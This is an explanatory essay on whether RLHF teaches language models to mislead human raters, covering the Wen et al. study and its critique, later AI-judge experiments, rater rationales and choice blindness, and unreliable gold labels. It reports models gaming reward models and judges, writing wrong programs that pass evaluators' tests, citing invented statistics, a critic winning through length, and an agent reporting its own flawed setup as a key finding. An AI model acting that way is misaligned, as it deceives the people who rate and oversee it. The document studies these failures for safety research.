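The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, it kept to one answer and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

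Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, usually three to five, while wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3 percent, but the trained model's was more convincing because it passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate, named parts and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

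Another problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line. The earlier program checked which bills the previous two customers had paid with. An evaluator saw at once that this would fail for the first customer, who has nobody in front of them. The later program was also wrong, but its error was less obvious. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

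Wen and colleagues tried to catch such answers automatically with a probe, a small classifier used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A similar probe ranked a sabotaged program above a normal one 99.3 percent of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code.

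### Why these were mistakes

The evaluators judged whether answers were correct and earned more when they judged correctly, so even someone who enjoyed a well-argued wrong answer had a reason to reject it. A rise in the false positive rate therefore means that more people were mistaken in the way Joel is.

The preferences of people who vote on Chatbot Arena may still have contributed to the evaluators' mistakes. These voters may like detailed, confident arguments for their own sake, and a reward model trained on their votes would score such arguments higher. The chat model would then learn to write them for right and wrong answers alike, and an evaluator with three minutes and a long passage could accept a wrong answer because it was argued well.

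Nobody told the evaluators the right answers and asked them to judge again, so we don't know how many would have changed their verdicts. Most presumably would have, since they had no reason to call an answer correct once they believed it was wrong. But we can't learn from the study which answers they would rather have received.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and reran part of its training, intending to build on the work. They got the same result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the original study's starting model chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

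This seemed to happen because the model didn't receive most of the passage. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. This is an estimate, since GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong answer even with the full text.

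The reward model scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. This was a bit like giving a student one page of a novel and having a teacher who has never read the novel grade the student's essay. The student usually can't know the right answer and the teacher can't check it, but the teacher can still reward an essay that sounds good.

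Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits. A table in the appendix does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the chat model's inputs, even though the chat model received part of it, so a reader could easily take the omissions as shorthand.

They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full passage to both the chat model and the reward model. This required a newer chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the original one couldn't handle passages this long. They also had the chat model reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model which of the chat model's quotations appeared in the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

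This is strong evidence that the original setup kept the model from learning the task, but weaker evidence about what made the answers misleading. When Chandna and colleagues kept their other changes but went back to shortened passages for the chat model and no passage for the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove that pattern, and the researchers didn't test which. Elsewhere they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text, which goes further than this comparison supports.

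Their definition of the problem is also narrower than the original one, because they looked only for reward rising while accuracy fell. In the human study, approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model like that could pass their test and still mislead people.

Most importantly, the rerun had no human evaluators, so it measured accuracy but not the false positive rate. A model can give fewer wrong answers while the remaining ones become more convincing. If evaluators had accepted 46.7 percent of the wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2 percent after it, as in the original study, each wrong answer would have been more likely to fool them after training. But because accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, the number of wrong answers they accepted would still have fallen, from about 24 in every 100 answers to about 20.

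The critics didn't rerun the other reading reward or the programming task. Their computing budget allowed only one run at a time, and each took about three days. They argue that the other reading reward has the same fault, since the reward model had never received the passages.

The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read, though the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. A more basic reservation is that the researchers trained the model to pass two easy tests and then asked people who mostly use easy tests to judge its programs, so it isn't surprising that more wrong programs got through. But if hurried evaluators do check programs this way, training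 on their verdicts would create much the same incentive.

### The reply

Wen's team replied in a statement posted on an online forum with a version of the critique. They describe their models as model organisms, meaning systems that researchers build with a particular flaw to study its effects. They write that they deliberately built flaws into the rewards but never instructed or trained the models to deceive human evaluators. They also defend the setup as realistic, because common training software cuts off long texts and many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

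The last point has some merit. A person with three minutes can't read a passage that normally takes 15 or more, so a reward model with no passage is an exaggerated version of a real limitation. But it doesn't match the ratings behind the first reading reward very well, because those raters had no time limit and, according to Chandna and colleagues, had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

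The reply is less convincing about the chat model. Raters being hurried is a reason to limit what the reward model receives, but not to hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The worry is that human feedback will teach a model that could give the right answer to give a convincing one instead, but in most of these cases the model had no way to find the right answer.

Calling the flaws part of the design is also hard to reconcile with the original paper. Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with experiments that use rewards "designed to be hacked", and said they were studying behavior that emerges naturally from standard practices. Other researchers accepted this description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in behavior, presents the study as a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of the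 problem.

The faults in the training don't invalidate the human study. The evaluators had the passages, the time limits were the same for both versions, and nobody told them which version they were judging. They accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had made those answers convincing. So people can miss errors in this kind of writing even when they are paid to find them. The critique does make it unclear whether ordinary RLHF would produce such answers when the model has the information it needs, and how large the effect would be.

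Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they think feedback from hired raters is importantly different.

### Later experiments with AI judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with corrected training. Several later experiments instead train a model on an AI judge's approval. They use tasks with known answers, so researchers can see whether the judge starts to accept more wrong answers.

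In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers, and learn from the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65 to 91 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same method and data, the judge didn't become more lenient and accuracy rose slightly.

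After training, judges from other model families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers, so the model hadn't merely exploited a quirk of one judge. The original judge could recognize most of these errors. It accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when its instructions only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2 percent when it had to work out its own answer before comparing. These two conditions resemble naive and informed verdicts from the same rater, with the extra information coming from the judge's own work.

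Zhou deliberately kept the model from reasoning step by step, which is why its accuracy was so low. The handicap resembles the missing passages in the reading task, and Zhou gives a formula that shows why it matters:

$$a - c = (1 - c)\,f - c\,m$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $c$ is the share that are correct, $f$ is the false positive rate, and $m$ is the share of correct answers the judge rejects. The gap between approval and correctness can't be larger than $1 - c$, the share of answers that are wrong. It can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20 percent of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time. When Zhou let the models reason, they solved 76 to 88 percent of the problems, and the gap shrank from about 74 points to 9 to 13 points.

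The dispute about the reading task is therefore partly about how often the models people use are still wrong. When a model can usually find the right answer, it can reliably earn approval by giving it. On problems beyond its ability, it can earn more approval only by sounding right, and raters often can't check the answers to those problems either.

Training can also go wrong without a handicap. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a capable Gemini model on hard math problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The trained model's accuracy rose from a little under two-thirds to about 73 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising and its verdicts became less reliable. The researchers then trained the model to critique its own solutions as well. With these critiques, the judge stayed reliable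 for much longer, and accuracy reached about 75 percent and held up. They had to limit the critiques to 150 words because in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy also improved at first, then collapsed as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1 percent of the problems prevented the collapse. The corrected reading model might therefore also have become more misleading with longer training. Chandna and colleagues stopped after 536 training steps, when accuracy was still much higher than at the start.

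The pattern also appears in problems without a single right answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AI graders to check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. As training went on, a weak grader gave models credit for meeting more criteria, but the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science.

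People might not accept the same wrong answers as an AI judge. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained a model to write sales pitches using feedback from simulated customers, then showed the pitches to real people. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), so some of what the model learned from simulated customers worked on real ones. But they were asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and a pitch can become more appealing without becoming less accurate.

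*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also measured misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got a perfect satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before training. In a shopping task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. So satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but these results don't show how often people believed false claims. To measure that, researchers would need to show people answers from before and after training and ask which claims are true.

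## What do raters' own explanations show about why they chose?

In Wen and colleagues' study, one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The evaluator's comment revealed this reason, which wouldn't have been clear from the verdict alone. Researchers call a rater's written reason for a verdict a rationale, and some datasets now include one with every comparison.

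Marta and Joel might each need only one sentence to explain why they voted for answer A. Marta could write that it is kinder to someone who feels ill, and Joel that answer B is wrong about antibiotics. Only Joel's reason contains a factual claim that someone could correct. Such explanations help only if raters know why they chose and say so, and there is a good deal of evidence that people often don't.

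### Ways of asking

Raters can explain a verdict in their own words or tick reasons on a list. Ticks are easy to count, but a list limits what raters can say and may suggest reasons that hadn't occurred to them. Suppose Joel prefers an answer because he thinks antibiotics cure colds. If his list offers "more accurate", "clearer" and "friendlier", he will tick "more accurate", and researchers won't learn about his mistaken belief. In free text he might mention it, or he might just write "better answer".

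It also matters whether raters are asked for reasons before or after they choose. A rater who explains a verdict afterwards may be making up a justification, while one who has to give a reason first may read more carefully, or may pick whichever answer is easier to defend. Lin and colleagues asked their experts for criteria and explanations only after the scoring, and suggest that some of what the experts wrote was rationalization. That could be why the stated criteria mostly didn't help a language model predict the scores, and why adding the experts' explanations of example scores didn't help much either.

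Researchers can also ask raters to quote the passage that decided their choice. If Joel quotes the line recommending the leftover pills, a pharmacist knows which belief to correct. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds estimates of which words annotators looked at while they compared answers. In a pair about flavorings for beef patties, attention was concentrated on the chosen answer's odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. These estimates don't depend on the rater's memory, but they can't show whether the annotator enjoyed the remark or was puzzled by it and chose the answer for some other reason.

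### What raters mention

The public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes a one- or two-sentence justification for each preference. Its creators searched these for keywords, so that a justification containing "accurate", for example, counted toward correctness. By this measure, 49.4 percent of justifications concerned correctness, 49.5 percent coherence and 31.2 percent length. A justification could count toward more than one category.

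The figures depend on how much people write. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, did not limit justifications to one or two sentences. Its justifications averaged 483 characters instead of 215 and mentioned each of these qualities more often. In the multilingual part of the newer dataset, where justifications averaged only 144 characters, people mentioned all of them less. Their fewer mentions of correctness are therefore not good evidence that they cared less about it.

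The word "accurate" doesn't show that a rater checked anything, either. Wu's annotator who called a false answer about Lucifer "specific and accurate" would have counted as citing correctness. But such a rationale is useful when researchers know the right answer. A rater who chooses a wrong answer and calls it accurate has probably made a mistake, whereas one who chooses it and calls it comforting may have a preference. Researchers could sort the verdicts by rationale, then give all the raters the facts and see whether the "accurate" verdicts change more than the "comforting" ones.

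Other researchers have a model supply the reasons. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), GPT-4o read 18,319 comparisons, including which answer the user had chosen, and explained each choice. This produced 4,469 different preferences. But GPT-4o saw only the conversation and the choice, which are not enough to tell Marta from Joel.

A model may also produce reasons for whichever choice it is told someone made. In one of Wu's tests, DeepSeek-V3 picked answer B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When the experimenter then thanked it for preferring A, it argued that A was stronger and B was confusing. This was unusual, since nine of the fifteen models tested accepted a false report of their choice at most 1.5 percent of the time. But the conversation still contained the reasons those models had just written. When it contained only the choice, without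 reasons, one model's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. GPT-4o also had no earlier reasons to draw on when it explained strangers' choices.

### Testing a stated reason

A rationale is most useful as a hypothesis. Suppose that several raters choose a wrong answer over a correct one and write "it cites statistics". Researchers can write a second version of the wrong answer, replacing the statistics with general statements of the same length, so that the new version isn't simply shorter. A third version keeps the statistics but comes with a note saying that they are invented. New raters, assigned at random, each compare one version with the same correct answer. The results might look like this:

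| Version of the wrong answer | Share of raters who choose it |
|---|---|
| With invented statistics | 60% |
| With general statements instead | 42% |
| With the statistics and the note | 43% |

The statistics add 18 points of support, with a margin of error of about 10 points if 200 raters judge each version. Almost all of that gain disappears when a note tells raters that the numbers are invented, so raters were probably treating statistics as a sign of accuracy. If support had stayed near 60 percent, raters would seem to like numbers whether or not they are true. The note might also make raters distrust the rest of the answer, which would exaggerate the drop.

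The same experiment can be used to check the rationales. If half the raters mention the statistics but removing them makes no difference, the raters were citing something that hadn't affected their choice. If hardly anyone mentions the statistics but removing them still produces an 18-point drop, they affected raters who didn't report it.

### Reasons that come after the choice

People can miss even a large influence on their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. According to Wu's summary, people preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and they talked instead about differences between the identical pairs.

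A rater who favors whichever answer is on the left of the screen would presumably still explain the choice by citing the answer's content. Randomly swapping the sides would reveal this bias, but reading more rationales wouldn't.

Choice-blindness experiments ask people to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson and colleagues first did this in 2005 with photographs of faces. People picked the face they preferred, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

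When Wu did the same with AI answers, annotators were counted as missing 91 percent of the swaps, but they may have noticed more. A swap counted as noticed only if the annotator's explanation said that the answer on the page wasn't the one they had chosen. Eleven of the 50 annotators said this for at least one of their four swaps. Nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Perhaps they assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or didn't think it was worth objecting.

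Some explanations of unnoticed swaps relied on details from the answer shown, and some were too vague to match either answer. Others matched the answer the annotator had originally chosen, so people sometimes remembered their reasons even when they didn't object to the swap. Explanations of swapped answers were about as long as explanations of real choices and took about as long to write, so researchers couldn't have used length or writing time to spot them.

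The material may have made the swaps easier to miss. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, so many may have had only a slight preference. If Joel saw the answer saying antibiotics don't work labeled as his choice, he would probably be more likely to object.

Wu treats choice blindness as a problem for the preference labels that go into RLHF. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the annotators chose before the swap, and ordinary rating platforms don't change people's choices. The experiment is better evidence about rationales. If people can write a plausible reason for an answer they rejected, a plausible reason for the answer they chose doesn't show why they chose it.

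### Whether explaining changes the verdict

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether asking for reasons changes people's verdicts on AI answers. A simple test would randomly assign raters to explain themselves before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Researchers can't measure the effect from a dataset in which everyone gives a reason, because it has no comparison group.

Explaining one verdict could still affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which secretly swapping the face people had chosen influenced their later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Those participants were misled about their own views, so ordinary explanations may have much less effect.

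A 1974 experiment gives some evidence about explaining before choosing. It used a gambling puzzle that also became a model for debriefing, in which researchers tell people what they did and ask whether they stand by it.

In one choice problem, a ticket is drawn from a box of 100. People can take a certain $1 million, or a gamble that pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. Many take the certain million. In a second version, the 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the choice is between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten. Many of the same people then choose the $5 million gamble. This breaks the sure-thing principle, which is that outcomes shared by both options shouldn't affect the choice.

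Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave hypothetical problems of this kind to 29 people. Those who had followed the principle then read an argument for breaking it, and those who had broken it read an argument for following it. All 29 then chose again, and 17 broke the principle. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the argument for breaking the principle more highly, but then mostly followed the principle.

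The order of the tasks may have changed people's choices, although the groups were small. The second experiment also shows the risk of treating the reasons people approve of as the reasons they act on.

### Letting people correct themselves

Slovic and Tversky's participants heard arguments from someone else, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with rules they had already accepted. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first considered six standard rules of rational choice. One was that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, should choose A over C. For each rule, participants could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their pay.

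People accepted the rules about 85 percent of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered six control rules that reversed the standard ones, such as choosing C over A in the same example. People accepted these only about 10 percent of the time.

Next, participants chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had accepted in 30 percent of cases and rules they hadn't accepted in 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. One rule was to choose the lottery with the better chance of paying more than any given amount. Ninety percent of people accepted this rule, and 85 percent of those then broke it at least once.

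Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only one rule, independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

| Conflicts with | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
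|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Control rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 percent as mistaken choices because people corrected them once they saw the conflict. But people also changed their choices in 20 percent of conflicts with the control rules, so some would apparently follow almost any rule they were shown. In the online experiment, the sensible rule did no better than its reverse, so those corrections are poor evidence that people had made a mistake by their own standards.

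The results conflict less with Slovic and Tversky's than they first seem to, because the high overall rate of corrections came mainly from rules other than independence. In the laboratory, people corrected only 34 percent of their violations of independence, left 47 percent unchanged, and dropped the rule in response to another 16 percent.

It is also unclear why some people accept a rule, see that they have broken it, and change nothing. Some may have been tired. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity and 40 percent at the last, though that increase could be chance. Others may not have understood the conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to prevent such misunderstandings by breaking the rules into steps small enough to seem self-evident. They showed 596 students the inconsistencies in their choices about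 hypothetical retirement investments. After reconsidering, the students followed almost all of the rules more often.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) tested how far Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion holds by reanalyzing the laboratory data one rule at a time. For just two of the six rules, people were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its reverse. One was the rule about A, B and C. Under the other, someone who picks A from three options should still pick A when one of the other two is no longer available. A new test of that second rule with 451 participants confirmed the result, with smaller effects.

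Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave people a fairer chance to reject the rules. They left out the control rules, because an absurd alternative might make the standard rule look better than it is. They let people revisit all the relevant choices, including those that involved no conflict, and they used lotteries where people might have a good reason to break the rule. For instance, someone who hates regret could sensibly turn down a lottery that had slightly better odds overall but carried a 20 percent chance of winning nothing when the other would have paid €30.

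With this design, about 70 percent of the clear-cut violations were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. A violation counted as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it, and as a mistake if they corrected their choices and finally accepted it. These categories apparently leave out people who accept a rule but keep breaking it, a large group in the earlier experiment. Even so, researchers who offer a debriefing can evidently get quite different rates of "mistakes" depending on which rules they offer and how they present the choices.

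### Debriefing people who rate AI answers

An endorsed preference is one a rater stands by after learning what caused it and what it led to. Nobody seems to have debriefed people who rate AI answers to test for this. Wu explained the swaps to annotators afterwards and let them withdraw their data, but didn't ask whether they stood by their original choices.

Researchers could adapt the gambling experiments by first asking raters which rules they want their verdicts to follow, such as "citations should count only if they support the claim". Raters would then judge pairs of answers that differ only in their citations. Anyone who broke a rule they had accepted could change the verdict, drop the rule, or keep both. To make the rule matter to raters, researchers could use it to select the answers a chatbot later gives to the raters' own questions.

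A debriefing needs evidence about the individual rater, because citations can add 18 points of support across a group and may still have had no effect on many of its members. A rater with no preference has about a 5 percent chance of choosing the version with irrelevant citations at least eight times out of ten, but less than a 1 percent chance of choosing it at least sixteen times out of twenty. Sixteen out of twenty is therefore a much better basis for telling someone that citations affected their choices.

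The choice-blindness experiments suggest another precaution, because people might accept and explain a false report about themselves. Some raters could be given a false report, for example that they favor answers with bold text when they don't, and be told the truth at the end. Suppose 50 percent of raters with a true report say they don't want to choose that way, and 30 percent of raters with a false report say the same. Then most of the first group's response could come from a general willingness to agree that they had been careless.

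Raters also need the facts about the answers. If Marta learned that she often chooses warmth over accuracy, she could reply that she wants warmth for something as minor as a cold. Joel could also stand by his choices after learning that he favors answers recommending antibiotics, because he still thinks antibiotics work.

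## What can be done when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers can correct Joel because doctors know that antibiotics don't cure colds. On harder questions, someone has to work out the gold label first, and they may get it wrong. If a rater then accepts a wrong correction, their judgment becomes less accurate, but the researchers will count the change as a corrected mistake.

### Where gold labels come from

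| Source | Cost | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of careful readers | Several people's reading time | Readers share a misunderstanding |
| Software tests | Time to write them, then almost nothing | Tests miss a bug or reject a working program |
| Expert review | Up to a day or more for a hard problem | Experts slip, disagree or leave the question unclear |
| Real outcomes | Weeks or years of waiting, and possible harm | Luck, or people misread what happened |
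| Machine-checked proof | Hours or days of computing for a major theorem | The formal statement doesn't match the question |

A panel helps most when its members make independent errors. If five readers each have an 80 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right 94 percent of the time. But if a passage is misleading and each reader has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right just 32 percent of the time. A panel also takes a lot of reading time. The stories in Wen and colleagues' reading task take 15 to 30 minutes each, so five careful readers would spend a combined 75 minutes or more on one story.

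Automatic checks are easy to repeat, but they can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics problems. In one problem, about a rope tied around three balls, a model gave the tension as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Software tests can also reject correct work, for instance by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned.

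Experts make mistakes too. The same audit covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists in condensed matter physics had written. The auditors repaired 29 and dropped one. Some faults are ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. A question in another set didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting energies differed by a factor of four.

Real outcomes are noisy. If one kind of advice works for 60 percent of people and another for 50 percent, researchers would need almost 400 people following each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Some of those people would be worse off for having followed the less effective advice.

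Machine-checked proofs are the most reliable source, because a computer verifies every step. They are also getting faster to produce: according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 built a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI assessed and affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof in mathematical physics, though as of November 12 the company hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof. Proofs also can't settle most questions people ask a chatbot, because those questions can't be written as theorems.

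Researchers can also create a gold label by planting an error in a good answer and treating the original as better. This works less well if the answers differ in other ways. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes pairs from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, in which the correct answer is artificially short and the flawed one is detailed. The missing detail can matter more than the planted flaw, so a rater who picks the detailed answer may have noticed the flaw and decided that it was minor.

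### What wrong labels do to the results

Suppose that 10 percent of the gold labels on a set of two-answer questions are wrong. A rater who is always right will score 90 percent against those labels. A rater who is right 95 percent of the time will score 86 percent, if their errors are independent of the label errors. If researchers show this second rater the labels and the rater copies all of them, the score rises to 100 percent, while the rater's real accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent.

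Random errors in the labels make real differences look smaller. With 10 percent of labels wrong, two raters whose accuracy differs by 20 points will appear to differ by only 16. Errors that a rater shares with the labels can distort the comparison more. A student who learned from the same outdated textbook as the person who wrote the labels could outscore an expert.

The more accurate the rater, the more often the label is at fault when they disagree:

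| Rater's real error rate | Disagrees with the label | Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 2% | 12% | 84% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

AI models have now reached the lower rows on some tests. Ansari and colleagues' physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the question or its gold label, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In four of the six sets, they examined only questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so these proportions don't apply to the sets as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42 to 48 percent of the apparent errors made by the five most accurate image-recognition models were on images flagged as mislabeled. AI judges did some of the flagging, and they missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

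A label can be right even when a strong model disagrees with it. For *The Shared Word* (2026), researchers checked 532 different answers to Dutch word puzzles that they had marked wrong, and found only three they should have accepted. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the label or the model is wrong. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight AI tests. The group verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

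### When the correction is the mistake

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighboring specialty considerably longer. The specialists supplied the answers, which the researchers turned into numbers that would be hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

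At first, Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers were all right.

Suppose an experiment used the original solutions as gold labels. A physicist picks Astra's answer over a rival one, reads a note from a leading specialist saying that Astra is wrong, and switches. The researchers would count this as a corrected mistake, but the physicist was right the first time. A colleague who read the same note and stuck with Astra would look stubborn, or perhaps too fond of Astra's style. So raters who keep a verdict after a correction may also do so because the correction is wrong.

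It would therefore make sense to recheck labels that well-qualified raters keep rejecting. But rechecking only the disagreements makes the results one-sided, because nobody would have a reason to check an answer that Astra and a specialist both got wrong in the same way. Two people are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a shared error is possible. Rechecking can also favor those whose answers are rechecked, and *The Shared Word* concludes that it is unfair to do this for only a few of the models in a comparison.

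*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for correcting labels that record which meaning a word has in a sentence. AI models can propose changes, but independent experts decide, using a rule fixed in advance. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five. In a rater experiment, the experts should also not know which answer the raters preferred. If the experts still can't settle a question, the researchers can report the results with and without it.

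### When the only informant is another AI

Specialists could check Astra's answers because they knew how to solve the problems. On some tasks, an AI model may know more than any expert the researchers can find, leaving another model as the only source of critique. Raters might then change many of their verdicts, and nobody could tell whether the new verdicts were better.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how such a critique could go wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's staff recognized the flaw because they know how to run such experiments, but a rater who had only Astra's report could easily have believed the finding. *How good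 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests in which none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

AI models can also be biased toward their own output. If a model with this bias wrote the critiques, it could steer raters away from the better answer, and every switch would look like a correction. A more capable critic may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce this kind of bias and could make it worse. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), however, AI judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

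A second AI model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that two models are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 questions and both be wrong on only one of those. If half of each model's errors are shared, they will agree on 90 and both be wrong on five. To work out this overlap from the agreement rate, researchers need to know how accurate each model is, which requires some questions with reliable gold labels.

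Researchers can still detect some problems without gold labels. Suppose models A and B each write an answer and a critique of both answers, and researchers randomly assign each rater to read one of the critiques. If 65 percent of raters choose A's answer after reading A's critique but only 40 percent do after reading B's, the verdict depends heavily on which critique they read. At least one critique must be leaving raters poorly informed or persuading them in some other way. But if both groups choose A's answer 65 percent of the time, both critiques could still have missed the same mistake.

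### Would today's results hold for more capable models?

The main reason to expect worse results is that models improve while raters' abilities stay about the same. As models improve, they presumably stop making obvious errors before subtle ones. Raters might, for example, accept 20 percent of answers with obvious errors but 80 percent of those with subtle ones.

| Errors in 100 answers | Wrong answers accepted | False positive rate |
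|---|---|---|
| 20 obvious, 10 subtle | 12 | 40% |
| 2 obvious, 8 subtle | 6.8 | 68% |

The better model is wrong less often, but its wrong answers are more likely to fool people. This would happen even if nobody trained the model on human approval, and such training could make the problem worse. People would also give the better model harder tasks, on which it might again be wrong 30 percent of the time. If most of those errors were subtle, raters would accept many more wrong answers than before.

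Even when nobody knows the right answer, a proposed answer may be easy to check. Nobody may be able to find the two prime factors of a very large number, for example, but a computer can quickly multiply two proposed factors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to train deception, sycophancy and other faults out of a model. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public tests showed which methods worked, so nobody had to rely on an agent's account of its own success. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, citing an argument that flawed human judgment on such tasks could let an AI agent's errors pass.

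Tests like these still depend on someone deciding what counts as sycophancy. A method could also raise the score without fixing the underlying fault, so Chen and colleagues checked their results on a test the agents hadn't used.

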